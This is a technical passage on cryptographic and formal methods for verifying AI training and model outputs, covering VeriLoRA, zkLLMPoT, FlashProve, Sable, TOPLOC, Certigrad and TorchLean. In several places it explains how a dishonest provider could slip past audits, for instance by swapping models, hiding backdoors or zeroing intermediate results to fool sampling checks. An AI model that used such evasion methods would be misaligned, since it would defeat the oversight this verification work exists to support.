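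This works very well for the verifier, but proving is still slow for the trainer. A single pass through 50,000 training images takes 3,125 steps of 16 images. Proving those steps one after another would take about 33 days, and image classifiers often need dozens of passes.

### Fine-tuning steps of large language models

Systems for language models start with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that keeps a large weight matrix W fixed, adds the product of two smaller matrices, B and A, and trains only those two. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. B can have just eight columns and A just eight rows, for a total of 65,536 weights. The proof doesn't shrink in proportion, because computing the gradients for B and A still involves all the fixed weights.

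Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe such a system in *zkLoRA*, which they later renamed VeriLoRA. It uses sumcheck for the matrix products and lookup tables for the rest. A single table of exponentials would be too large, so the system splits each input into five parts, looks up each part in a table of 65,536 entries, and multiplies the results. This works because e^(x+y) = e^x × e^y.

The tests used six models with 3 to 13 billion weights and one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. Proving one fine-tuning step on one text took between 122 and 249 seconds, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Checking the proof took less than four seconds. These times don't include the commitments to the intermediate results, which took another 156 to 554 seconds, more than half of the total.

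In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured VeriLoRA again and found a larger slowdown. Wang also worked on the VeriLoRA paper, so the new figures don't come from a rival group. The table gives their results for a model with 7 billion weights.

| Length of the text (tokens) | Proving one step | Checking | Proving time ÷ time for the plain step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 38 s | 12 s | 5,000 |
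| 512 | 76 s | 18 s | 9,000 |
| 2,048 | 253 s | 40 s | 11,100 |

Opening the commitments to the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds regardless of text length, while the work on intermediate results increased for longer texts. Memory was also a limit, since one step of a 13-billion-weight model on 2,048 tokens needed 45 GB, more than a 40 GB GPU has.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports much shorter times, 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step for texts of 2,048 tokens. Like Kaizen, it combines the steps into one final proof, which is 4 to 6 MB in size and takes less than 200 milliseconds to check. The trainer can also prove that it drew the batches by the declared method and kept to a quota for each data source. But Xia and colleagues found no figure for the model's size, so the comparison with VeriLoRA means little.

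ZKPROV (2025) links a language model and its answers to a dataset that an authority has signed, instead of proving individual training steps. This takes far less computation, but it can't show that the trainer followed a particular algorithm.

### A proof of the score

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave out the training as well. Their system, *zkLLMPoT*, has "proof of training" in its name, but what the trainer proves is the finished model's score on texts chosen by an auditor:

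1. The auditor decides how to calculate the score, for example as the model's average error in predicting the next word.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the texts.
4. The trainer runs the model on them and proves the score.

Because of this order, the trainer can't tune the model to the auditor's texts. The weights stay private, and the computation needed doesn't depend on how long the training was. The auditor could also compare the model's error on texts about two groups of people, or measure its error on a single text, since an unusually low error suggests that the model has memorised that text.

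Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, on texts of 512 tokens. They timed only the model's main operators, not a complete proof.

A company could prove the same score even if it had stolen the model, trained it on undeclared data, or planted a backdoor whose trigger did not appear in the auditor's texts. The proof is useful for claims about performance, because customers would otherwise have to trust the company's test results on private weights.

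### The cost of a complete run

At 250 seconds per step, VeriLoRA would need about eight years on one GPU for a million steps. With the commitments for the largest model, the total would be about 25 years. These estimates assume one text per step, but pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns from general text, uses batches of many texts.

The main obstacle is cost, rather than waiting time. Once the trainer has stored the weights after every step, many GPUs can prove different steps at the same time, and a thousand of them would do the eight years' work in three days, but the total cost would stay the same. If a training run costs $100 million and the proof takes a thousand times as much computation, the proof costs around $100 billion.

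*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, puts the overhead for training even higher, at roughly 500,000-fold, which would come to $50 trillion for the same run. It also warns that such proofs would reveal the model's architecture, which companies treat as a trade secret.

### The proposal for 2 to 10 per cent

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that an overhead of 2 to 10% is achievable. Their plan is to hash the intermediate results of the entire run and prove only small samples of it. This resembles the replay schemes with random audits, except that the trainer does the replaying and the auditor gets a proof without seeing the weights. It would work as follows:

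1. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a specification of the training step. The specification itself stays private.
2. In every step, the GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer and add the hashes to a chain. A device belonging to the auditor hashes the data that pass between the servers.
3. The auditor signs the end of the chain and only then draws steps and positions at random.
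4. The trainer loads the stored weights for a selected step, repeats the calculation and passes the requested values to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a simulated processor that produces a proof of the program it runs.
5. The program in the virtual machine compares the values with the published hashes and recalculates a sample of entries by the same floating-point rules as the GPU.

Without the device on the network, a trainer could publish a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. The device can't monitor traffic between GPUs inside one server.

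Sumcheck doesn't work in step 5 because it relies on exact arithmetic and GPUs round. The program therefore recalculates randomly chosen entries of each matrix product. With 4,605 entries checked, the probability that it misses an alteration of 1% of the entries is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. It would miss an alteration of 0.01% of the entries 63% of the time. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theorem for alterations below 1% and rely on the other checks to catch them.

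Their costs are for a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and a training budget of $100 million. Only part of the first row in this table was measured.

| Component | Share of the training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making GPU arithmetic repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight GPUs, then applied to the large one |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | estimate for an optimised program; a simpler one adds 1.6–3.3% |
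| Storing the weights of the last 100 steps (81 TB) | under 0.1% | estimate |
| Proofs for the auditor | about 0.33% | estimate |

The measured overhead was 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% for texts of 8,192, so it would probably be higher still for longer texts. The eight GPUs also divided the work in a way that is easy to make repeatable. Large runs usually split individual matrix products between GPUs too, and Peigné and colleagues estimate that this could add 6 to 10% to the time per step until someone writes a special program for it. For comparison, a working system cited by Xia and colleagues slows training by 11 to 36%. It commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning and later repeats a sample of the work on trusted hardware.

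The gap between 500,000-fold and 10% comes mostly from sampling. Baker and colleagues described methods that prove every operation. By the new proposal's figures, even a sampled proof of one complete step would take 1,024 GPUs seven hours and cost $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps in a run this way would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training. The $326,000 in the plan pays for ten such proofs and about 10,600 smaller ones, most of which check a single operation.

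Ten complete proofs of random steps would probably miss a few hundred altered steps, as would a small number of random replays. Checking only whether a step's input belongs to the committed dataset takes much less computation, so an auditor can check many more steps. If a trainer used only undeclared data in 250 of the 100,000 steps, checking about 1,840 random steps would give a 99% chance of finding at least one of them.

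Faulty chips would also silently corrupt a calculation between a hundred and a thousand times in a run of this size, according to Peigné and colleagues. An honest trainer could therefore fail a check, which would let a dishonest one blame its own failure on the hardware. The plan does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres or "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Several of the largest recent models are of this last type.

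Peigné and colleagues think a proof of concept could be ready for use in about three years, but they list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, the step that calculates the gradients. Kaizen does this for 10 million weights in whole-number arithmetic, but nobody has yet done it in the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic for a language model with even a million weights. If that can't be done, they would have to redesign the protocol.

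## FlashProve: a machine-checked protocol for proving which model gave an answer

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that proves which model gave an answer without revealing the model's weights. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at the universities EPFL and MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. A network answers a question using only its forward pass, so a proof of an answer doesn't have to cover the backward pass. Proving the backward pass is the riskiest open problem in Peigné and colleagues' plan for proving training.

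Anthropic presents such proofs as a defence against routing services that secretly swap the model and attackers who tamper with replies, according to its announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). Outside auditors also can't tell whether the model they tested is the one customers get. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, current methods look good enough to prove which version of a model is running.

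Until recently, such proofs took far too long for large models. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described them as thousands of times slower than ordinary use of the model. Anthropic measured FlashProve on a model with 400 billion weights and found that it takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model over the same text normally.

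### Committing to the weights

The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token. FlashProve requires a model of this type. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper about a competing system, describes the cryptography.

The provider first converts the weights to whole numbers and encodes them with a Reed–Solomon code, which adds redundancy so that changing any weight changes many encoded values. Suppose a model has two weights, 3 and 5. The provider stores the heights of the line y = 3 + 5x at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 8, 13, 18 and 23. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so any change to the weights alters at least three of the four heights. A verifier who checks one random height has at least a 75% chance of noticing the change. The provider puts the encoded values into a Merkle tree, and the published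 commitment fixes them.

Each proof has to open some of these values, however, and two heights are enough to work out the line and both weights. To keep the weights secret, the provider mixes in random numbers. With y = 3 + 5x + rx², where r is random and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime, one height reveals nothing about the weights. But anyone who has the heights at x = 1 and x = 2 can cancel r. Four times the first height minus the second is 4(8 + r) − (13 + 4r) = 19, which is three times the first weight plus twice the second.

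A commitment that hides the weights in this way can be used only a limited number of times, which is presumably why FlashProve's covers at most 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, after which the provider has to repeat the 39-minute set-up. This hardly matters, since a single GPU would need nearly five years to prove that many full-length requests.

### Making and checking a proof

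For each request, the provider runs the whole-number version of the model on a window of at most 1,024 tokens. It commits to the intermediate results, encoded like the weights, and proves that they are consistent with one another. As in proofs of training, it uses lookup tables for steps that are neither sums nor products, and a hash of the earlier parts of the proof determines which positions to open. The provider loads the weights in layer-sized portions, so it can handle the whole model on one GPU.

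| Step | Anthropic's results for Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Set-up | 39 minutes, for about 16 million requests |
| Making proofs | about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU |
| Memory | 80 GB on the GPU and about 290 GB in the host computer |
| Download | 18.78 MB per request, plus 6.5 MB for the commitment |
| Checking one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |

FlashProve takes about 3.7 minutes to prove a full batch of 24 windows (24,576 tokens), or about nine seconds per request. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's comparison, the earlier system VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. The company Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model but has not published its code.

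Across Anthropic's runs, the overhead was about 72 times relative to vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, on eight H100s. At the heaviest load, it was 94 times. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, specifies that the baseline is the time vLLM takes to process a prompt. GPUs read all the tokens of a prompt together but write a reply one token at a time, which takes longer per token, so the overhead should be smaller compared with an ordinary conversation.

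A provider doesn't have to prove every answer. If customers could demand a proof for one request in a thousand, chosen after the provider had replied, the proofs would add 7 to 9% to GPU time by the same measure. If a provider swapped the model for 1% of requests, 299 such checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one swap, by the same arithmetic as for random replays of training steps. This assumes that each check reliably recognises a swapped model.

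### One token at a time

By default, a FlashProve proof shows that a single token is the model's top choice after the text in the window. The rest of the window is only input, so the proof for the last token could still be valid if somebody had changed an earlier sentence of the reply. Anthropic's figure of 110 tokens per second counts the tokens the model reads, but under the default policy, one GPU certifies only about one token every nine seconds.

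One token is also weak evidence of which model generated the others, because different models often produce the same next token. After "the United States of", nearly all of them would produce "America". If a cheaper model matches the expensive one on 80% of tokens, a provider who secretly used it would pass a check of one token 80% of the time, but a check of ten randomly chosen tokens only about 11% of the time, assuming the disagreements are independent.

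An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply. According to Ticong, Anthropic found that this made no measurable difference in speed, which is plausible because the network calculates scores for all positions of the window in one pass. But the policy uses a looser rule that also accepts tokens the model doesn't rank first. A reply passes if it is likely enough under the model, by limits that the system's user sets, so another model or a person may still have written it.

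Most chatbots choose partly at random among likely words, and FlashProve doesn't check those random choices. It also has no rule for where a reply must end, so if someone cuts off the last paragraph, the rest passes as a shorter reply.

### The integer model

The rounding differences that complicate training replays also affect answers. If two candidate words have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and all later words depend on that choice. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one correct result. Like Solberg's Sable, FlashProve therefore uses an integer model, a version of the network rewritten in whole-number arithmetic.

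Solberg defines each operation of such a model for Qwen, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Before a matrix product, the program divides each row by the smallest power of two that brings every number between −127 and 127, then rounds the results. For the row 1000, −37, 4, it divides by 8 to get 125, −4.625 and 0.5, which round to 125, −5 and 1. Scaled back up, the row is 1000, −40 and 8, so rounding has doubled the smallest number. The program then computes the matrix product exactly.

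Whole numbers can also become too large for the prime that the proof system uses. With the prime 101, 60 + 60 leaves a remainder of 19, so a cheat could claim that 60 + 60 = 19. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, which makes the calculations fast but is easier to exceed than a larger prime. Solberg proves limits on the quantities in every equation, so that an equation that holds for the remainders also holds for the whole numbers. FlashProve uses a 64-bit prime, which is billions of times larger than Sable's.

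Rounding changes what the model writes. FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit model differed on the most likely next token at 6.8% of positions in one set of Wikipedia texts and 9.4% in another. If the differences were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout, even at the lower rate. Anthropic also checked 192 stored replies written by the ordinary floating-point model, and none matched the integer model's top choice at every position.

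A provider who wants to prove whole replies under the strict rule therefore has to serve the integer model, because an honest reply from the usual version will normally fail the check. FlashProve's integer model also differs from the one Meta released, because a third party compressed the weights to 4 bits and Anthropic then rewrote the calculation in integers.

Anthropic ran no standard tests of the integer model's abilities, so it is unclear how much these differences matter. Solberg ran such tests on two Qwen3 models with about 30 billion weights each. The integer versions scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, which consists of exam questions, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. The older Qwen2.5-32B agreed with its integer version on the next token at only 86.3% of positions.

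### What Anthropic proved in Lean

Anthropic used Lean to prove that the protocol has the three properties every zero-knowledge proof needs: completeness (an honest provider can convince the verifier), soundness (a dishonest one cannot, except with a tiny probability) and zero knowledge.

The release contains two verifiers. The reference verifier is slow and written in Lean, with a proof that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The other is a fast C++ program for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, but nobody has proved that they always agree. An attacker would look for a false proof that only the C++ verifier accepts, and ordinary tests can easily miss one. Customers with a lot at stake could run the Lean verifier, but they would still have to trust Lean, its compiler, and their own reading of the theorem.

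Anthropic did not formally verify the program that makes the proofs. This doesn't endanger soundness, because the soundness theorem covers every possible prover, including a malicious one. But a bug in the program could compromise secrecy. If it made the "random" numbers predictable, every proof could leak information about the weights. Anthropic also warns that the time taken to make a proof could reveal something about the weights, which the zero-knowledge theorem doesn't cover. The proof hides only the weights, so outsiders can learn the model's architecture.

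Anthropic also doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean text and the running code describe the same protocol, Help Net Security reports. Somebody has to compare them by hand, and the release includes an interactive viewer for this. According to ENTER.CO's *FlashProve*, the improvements that made the system fast came from Anthropic's model Claude. A computer can check the steps of a Lean proof, whoever wrote them, but people have to read the statement being proved themselves.

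Succinct, a company that develops proof systems, describes a similar project in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*. Its engineers had Claude write formal proofs for one of their papers, then compared the Lean theorems with the English ones. The work exposed an error in 30 pages of mathematics. The paper had called a protocol perfectly zero-knowledge, which means that it reveals nothing. The protocol was only statistically zero-knowledge, which means that it may reveal a negligible amount, and that guarantee holds only if the verifier follows the rules.

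### A true theorem about a faulty instruction

Succinct also makes SP1 Hypercube, a zero-knowledge virtual machine that follows RISC-V, a public standard for processors. In October 2025, Succinct and the security company Nethermind announced that they had verified the core of SP1 in Lean, covering 62 instructions. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026), a review for the Ethereum Foundation, explains what the theorems cover and describes an error they did not rule out.

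The proofs add four axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. One turns off an optional feature for communicating with a host computer. Two assert that a check of memory permissions always succeeds. This is probably true for SP1, but the check contains a loop that was too long for Lean to work through. The fourth states that SP1's memory protection is off. If a user turns it on, SP1's rules no longer force every instruction to come from the loaded program, and the theorems don't apply.

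The error is in how SP1 handles JALR, an instruction that makes the processor jump to another address. Under the RISC-V standard, the processor adds two numbers and then sets the last binary digit of the sum to zero, so 1,000 + 5 leads to address 1,004. SP1 skips the second step and requires the sum to be divisible by 4, so it gets 1,005 and cannot make a proof. SP1 passed 62 of the 64 official RISC-V tests, which exposed this error; the other failure was on an instruction that it has never supported. Gunton expects little practical harm, because compilers almost never produce such jumps.

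The Lean theorem about JALR is still true. It applies only when the sum is divisible by 4, and the last binary digit is then already zero, so the missing step makes no difference. Anyone who read only the announcement would have thought the theorem covered every jump.

According to a comment in the code, a newer version of SP1 would make it possible to prove this condition instead of assuming it. That would not have exposed the error either, because the theorems show that any step SP1 accepts is correct, and SP1 rejects the jumps in question. Only an attempt to prove the converse, that SP1 accepts every correct step, would have failed and revealed the error. The theorems also cover only one step at a time, so a guarantee for a whole program depends on other parts that were not verified, including the one that keeps memory consistent between steps.

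Anthropic's FlashProve theorems include completeness, which the SP1 proofs lack. A reader still has to check them for extra axioms and for conditions that exclude some inputs, and confirm that the GPU program computes the integer model defined in Lean.

### Sable: whole replies from public weights

A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, bit for bit, and the rule for where the reply ends, so nobody can pass off a shortened reply as complete. Sable also covers random word choices. The customer sends a random number, and the provider hashes it together with the prompt, the settings and the commitment to the weights. The hash determines every choice, so the provider cannot try different seeds until it gets an answer it likes. It could still refuse to answer until a customer sends a number that produces such an answer.

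The customer has to see the complete prompt, including any instructions that the company adds. If the company hides the beginning of the prompt, the proof covers a different text from the one the customer has, and the verifier rejects it.

On one GPU, Solberg proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, which costs 6.4 cents at that GPU's rental price. The proof is 134.8 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Generating the proof took 50 times as long as running the integer model in Solberg's own software, and about 90 times as long as running the model in a standard serving program. Sable can prove texts of 16,384 tokens, 16 times FlashProve's limit.

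Sable doesn't hide the weights. It encodes them at twice their original length, and half of the encoded values are enough to reconstruct the rest, just as two of the four heights determine the line. Sable stores the encoded weights in columns of 4.2 million groups of values, and each proof reveals 153 random groups from every column. By Solberg's calculation, a customer who kept about 19,000 proofs could work out every weight. Until somebody adds a layer that hides the weights, companies can therefore use Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

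### FlashProve-Next: testing samples of the real computation

Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that proofs about integer models cover a calculation that companies don't run. An honest company that serves the ordinary floating-point model will sometimes be unable to produce a proof. Song adds that these failures can leak information, because whether a proof succeeds depends on hidden intermediate results.

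Song's system doesn't change the server's arithmetic. While the model answers, a program records intermediate results, and the provider later commits to them. The provider then proves a random sample of the calculations. Each proof recalculates the result from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output is within the possible rounding error. Because every check starts from recorded values, rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer.

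At the default settings, the guarantee begins only when half of the computation or half of the tokens are wrong. A provider can do just under half of the work incorrectly, or replace just under half of the tokens in every reply, and still be sure of passing. Stricter limits require more samples:

| Share of wrong computation or tokens at which the guarantee begins | Samples per proof |
|---|---|
| 50% | 315 |
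| 30% | 615 |
| 20% | 981 |
| 10% | 2,073 |

The samples fall into three groups, with 105 in each at the default setting. If half of a group's calculations are wrong, the probability that 105 random samples all miss them is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The probability has to be this small because the provider derives the random choices by hashing its own commitments, so it can change something irrelevant and try again. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success is about 2⁻⁴¹, or one in two trillion. Lowering the limit on wrong calculations from 50% to 10% makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

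Song chose the default to catch providers who cut costs. A provider who sends a request to a cheaper model gets almost every calculation wrong, so 315 samples are more than enough to detect the switch. An attacker who changes one sentence of a long reply stays far below the limit, and Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee.

A provider could also avoid much of the computation undetected by setting the intermediate results for the earlier text to zero from the sixth of 80 layers onwards. Song estimates that this would skip 92% of the computation for that text, and that the system would count only about 4% of the work as wrong. Song considers the trick too exotic to defend against, since its only use is to fool this proof system. Its effect on the quality of answers has not been measured.

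The prototype is also at a much earlier stage than FlashProve. Proving one response from a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time with 153 samples. That many samples is enough only if someone other than the provider supplies the random choices and the user accepts a higher risk of error, up to one in a million. Song has not yet completed the zero-knowledge argument for this version.

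### TOPLOC: fingerprints for verifiers who have the model

A verifier who has the weights can use a check that takes much less computation. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records short fingerprints of the model's intermediate results while generating a reply. The verifier runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the results with the fingerprints. TOPLOC makes the fingerprints with a locality-sensitive hash, which changes little when the numbers change little. An ordinary hash would be useless here because different GPUs round differently.

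The verifier can process the finished reply in one pass instead of generating it again word by word. According to the lay summary of *TOPLOC*, checking takes a fraction of the original computation. In their tests, Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision with no false alarms, even when the provider and verifier used different types of GPU.

A similar method, DiFR, can detect from two output tokens whether a provider has compressed the model to 4 bits, according to MATS, a research programme that pairs new AI researchers with mentors. Given one honest run and one compressed run, DiFR identifies the compressed one more than 99.9% of the time.

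These results are experimental, and there is no proven limit on what a provider could change undetected if it designed its changes to evade the fingerprint. For public models, or among companies that share a model, the low overhead may justify that risk. Customers of a company that keeps its weights private can't use the method.

### Connecting an answer to a training run

A customer also needs to know that the commitment is to the promised model. If the provider is the only source of the commitment, it can commit to a cheaper model and correctly prove that this model answered. Ticong therefore stresses that a trusted party has to vouch for the commitment. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from a public model's weights. For a private model, an auditor could demand proofs for the answers to its test questions and publish the commitment they match. Customers whose proofs match that commitment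 would then know that the proven tokens came from the weights the auditor tested.

People checking the proofs would not know where the weights came from. The dishonest spam-filter trainer could commit to the false weights and prove that every verdict came from them. A provider could also make valid proofs for a model with a backdoor, even for its answers to messages that contain the trigger.

A proof of training ends with a commitment to the finished weights, so a customer could in principle trace an answer back to the training data. But training produces floating-point weights or, in systems such as Kaizen, weights in a different whole-number format, so somebody would also have to show that the integer model came from those weights. Solberg's proofs don't show this because they refer only to the integer model. Solberg has published the conversion program, so anyone can repeat the conversion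 for a public model. For private weights, the provider would have to prove the conversion too.

FlashProve's users have no such chain yet, and few may need one soon. Anthropic labels the published code an unmaintained research artifact, and UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy it.

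## Formally verified training code: Certigrad, TorchLean and the hardware beneath them

A replay, an attestation or a zero-knowledge proof can show that the declared training program ran, but the program may contain a mistake. If the code that calculates gradients has a wrong sign, every replay reproduces the same wrong weights. Such mistakes are hard to notice because noisy data or a poorly chosen model can spoil training in the same way. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) mentions a model whose error kept growing in the middle of training. The model was built with Theano, a library then almost ten years old. After various experiments, Theano's developers agreed that their code was probably at fault, but they had not found the cause. Selsam, Liang and Dill wrote a training system called Certigrad in Lean and proved that it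 calculates gradients correctly.

### A gradient in two steps

Training programs calculate gradients backwards, starting from the error. Record A of the spam filter has four links and the label 1. With all weights at zero, the program first computes the difference d between score and label, 0 − 1 = −1, and then the error, ½ × d × d = 0.5.

On the way back, the program first computes how fast the error changes with d. Because d appears twice in the product, it contributes ½ × (−1) = −0.5 twice, for a total of −1. Each unit of the weight for links changes d by 4, so the gradient for that weight is −1 × 4 = −4.

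Suppose a programmer forgets to add the two contributions, so the second overwrites the first. The gradient is then −2. The same happens for every record and every weight, so the first training step gives weights of 0.075, −0.075 and 0 instead of 0.15, −0.15 and 0. Halving all the weights doesn't change the sign of any score, so the filter still classifies all four records correctly. A tester would notice only that the filter learns rather slowly. In a larger network, the program uses some values once and others several times, so the bug would shrink some parts of the gradient more than others and push the weights in a wrong direction.

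Selsam and colleagues give the example of a program meant to compute the derivative of log(1 + eˣ), a smooth relative of ReLU. The correct derivative is eˣ/(1 + eˣ), but the program returns 1/(1 + eˣ). Both formulas give 0.5 at x = 0, so a test at that point passes. At x = 2 the correct value is 0.88, but the program returns 0.12. When they tried to prove in Lean that the program was correct for every x, they had to prove that 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ). This equation is false, so the proof can't be completed, but its right-hand side is the formula the program should have used.

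### What Certigrad's theorem covers

Certigrad also handles networks that draw random numbers while they run, which makes the calculated gradient vary from one run to the next. Its main theorem is that the gradient is right on average:

average of the calculated gradients = gradient of the average error.

If the true gradient is 2, for example, the program may return 1 half the time and 3 the other half.

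The theorem requires that each operation in the network has a unique name, that the final values are single numbers, and that the derivatives and integrals in the calculation exist. It also requires that the order of differentiating and averaging can be swapped. Selsam and colleagues wrote a program that tries to prove these conditions for a given network. It succeeded for a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then reconstructs them.

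Certigrad's developers assumed the usual rules for real numbers and integrals as axioms rather than constructing both from first principles. This is risky because one false axiom can make every statement provable. For example, if x/x = 1 held even for x = 0, then 1 = 0/0 = (0 × 0)/0 = 0 × (0/0) = 0 × 1 = 0. Their first set of axioms left out some necessary conditions. After they corrected it, the theorem needed two more conditions, but the training code did not have to change. The proof had already exposed two mistakes in a faster version of the gradient code.

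The program that ran also differed from the one in the theorem. It used floating-point numbers instead of real numbers, and it used Eigen, an unverified library, for matrix calculations. This version of Certigrad trained the autoencoder on images of handwritten digits as well as Google's TensorFlow did, and took only 7% longer per pass through the data. The proof adds no training time because Lean needs to check it only once.

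### TorchLean: one definition for running and proving

People who verify a neural network today usually train it in PyTorch, convert it to another file format and load it into a separate verification tool. The conversion can alter the network, in which case the tool's proof applies to a different network from the one in use. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) avoids the conversion by having the programmer define the network once, in Lean, with commands that resemble PyTorch's.

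TorchLean turns this definition into a list of operations, each using only earlier results. For a layer that computes ReLU(Wx + b), the list is a multiplication, an addition and a ReLU. TorchLean uses the same list to run the network, calculate gradients and prove theorems, but with different kinds of numbers. It uses real numbers for theorems about gradients, 32-bit floating-point numbers for running the network, and intervals for bounding its output.

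In TorchLean, the dimensions of every table of numbers are part of its type, so Lean rejects a network whose layers don't fit together. The programmer also has to spell out steps that other libraries perform silently. Suppose a classifier scores two messages on two categories, giving (1, 2) and (3, 4), and should then add 10 to each message's first score and 20 to its second, to get (11, 22) and (13, 24). A program that instead adds 10 to both of the first message's scores and 20 to both of the second's gets (11, 12) and (23, 24). This table has the right size, so an ordinary program would keep using it.

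TorchLean's gradient theorem applies to any such list of operations over the real numbers, provided that the derivative rule for each operation is correct. It states that the backward calculation gives exactly the derivative of the whole network, which rules out the overwriting bug in the spam filter. ReLU needs separate treatment because it has no derivative at zero. Other parts of TorchLean have weaker guarantees or none:

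| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Gradients over the real numbers | Proved, if each operation's own derivative rule is correct |
| Translation of programs into the list | Proved for a restricted set of programs that only run the network forwards |
| Bounds on the output | Proved for some operations |
| Lean's model of 32-bit arithmetic | Proved to match "calculate exactly, then round", except for overflow and special values |
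| Bounds from outside solvers | Lean checks the result; the solver needs no trust |
| GPU programs and the chip's own arithmetic | Assumed to agree with the definitions in Lean |

The last row matters most for large models because TorchLean needs GPUs to handle them. As with the C++ and GPU programs in FlashProve, no theorem shows that this GPU code matches the Lean text.

### Interval bounds on a small layer

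To prove that a network behaves well for a whole range of inputs, TorchLean calculates with intervals. Suppose a layer has two inputs, x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1, and computes

u = ReLU(x + y) and v = ReLU(x − y).

The sum x + y lies between 1 + 0 = 1 and 2 + 1 = 3. The difference x − y is smallest when x is smallest and y is largest, so it lies between 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 0 = 2. ReLU changes neither interval because neither contains negative numbers. These two calculations bound the layer's outputs for all of the infinitely many inputs in the given ranges. The same method can bound the weights that poisoned training data could produce.

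Suppose the network outputs u − v. The intervals alone place the output between 1 − 2 = −1 and 3 − 0 = 3. But u − v = (x + y) − (x − y) = 2y, which lies between 0 and 2. The interval method cannot prove that the output is never negative, because it treats u and v as if they varied independently. In a deep network, this overestimate of the range grows from layer to layer.

A family of methods called CROWN keeps formulas in x and y instead of plain intervals, so that x can cancel as it does here. Where ReLU bends, these methods bound it with straight lines above and below. For example, if z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. The resulting bounds are tighter than plain intervals but take longer to compute.

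### Which networks TorchLean verified

George and colleagues first verified a digit classifier with 64 inputs, ten outputs and no hidden layer. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly. For 318 images, a checker written in Lean confirmed that changing every pixel value by up to 0.02 could not alter the answer.

The TorchLean paper reports results on 30 digit-classifier problems in the style of a yearly verification competition. Plain interval bounds solved none, and TorchLean's version of CROWN solved six. An outside solver produced good enough bounds for 13, but these count as verified only once the Lean checker confirms them.

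The competition test used Lean's built-in floating-point numbers for speed. Lean's small proof-checking core cannot inspect these numbers, so the result comes from running a checking program. That makes it weaker than a theorem, although George and colleagues label the checked results "Lean-verified".

TorchLean's own model of 32-bit arithmetic is open to inspection but very slow. In a test with a small neural controller, one stage of the training took about 1,212 seconds with it, about 80,000 times as long as the 0.015 seconds in PyTorch. TorchLean can also run small language models and image generators, but George and colleagues use these to show that the software works and don't prove that the trained networks behave well.

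### When the deployed network leaves the proven bounds

Most tools for verifying networks prove bounds on the output that exact arithmetic would give. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a network's output can fall outside these bounds when it runs, even if the tool handles its own rounding correctly.

Suppose a network has to compute 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 100 − 100 with three significant digits. From left to right, no step needs rounding, so a tool that follows this order proves lower and upper bounds of 1. A GPU that starts with 100 and adds the small numbers one at a time loses all three to rounding and gets 0, so the tool's bounds don't hold for this GPU, although they are correct for exact arithmetic.

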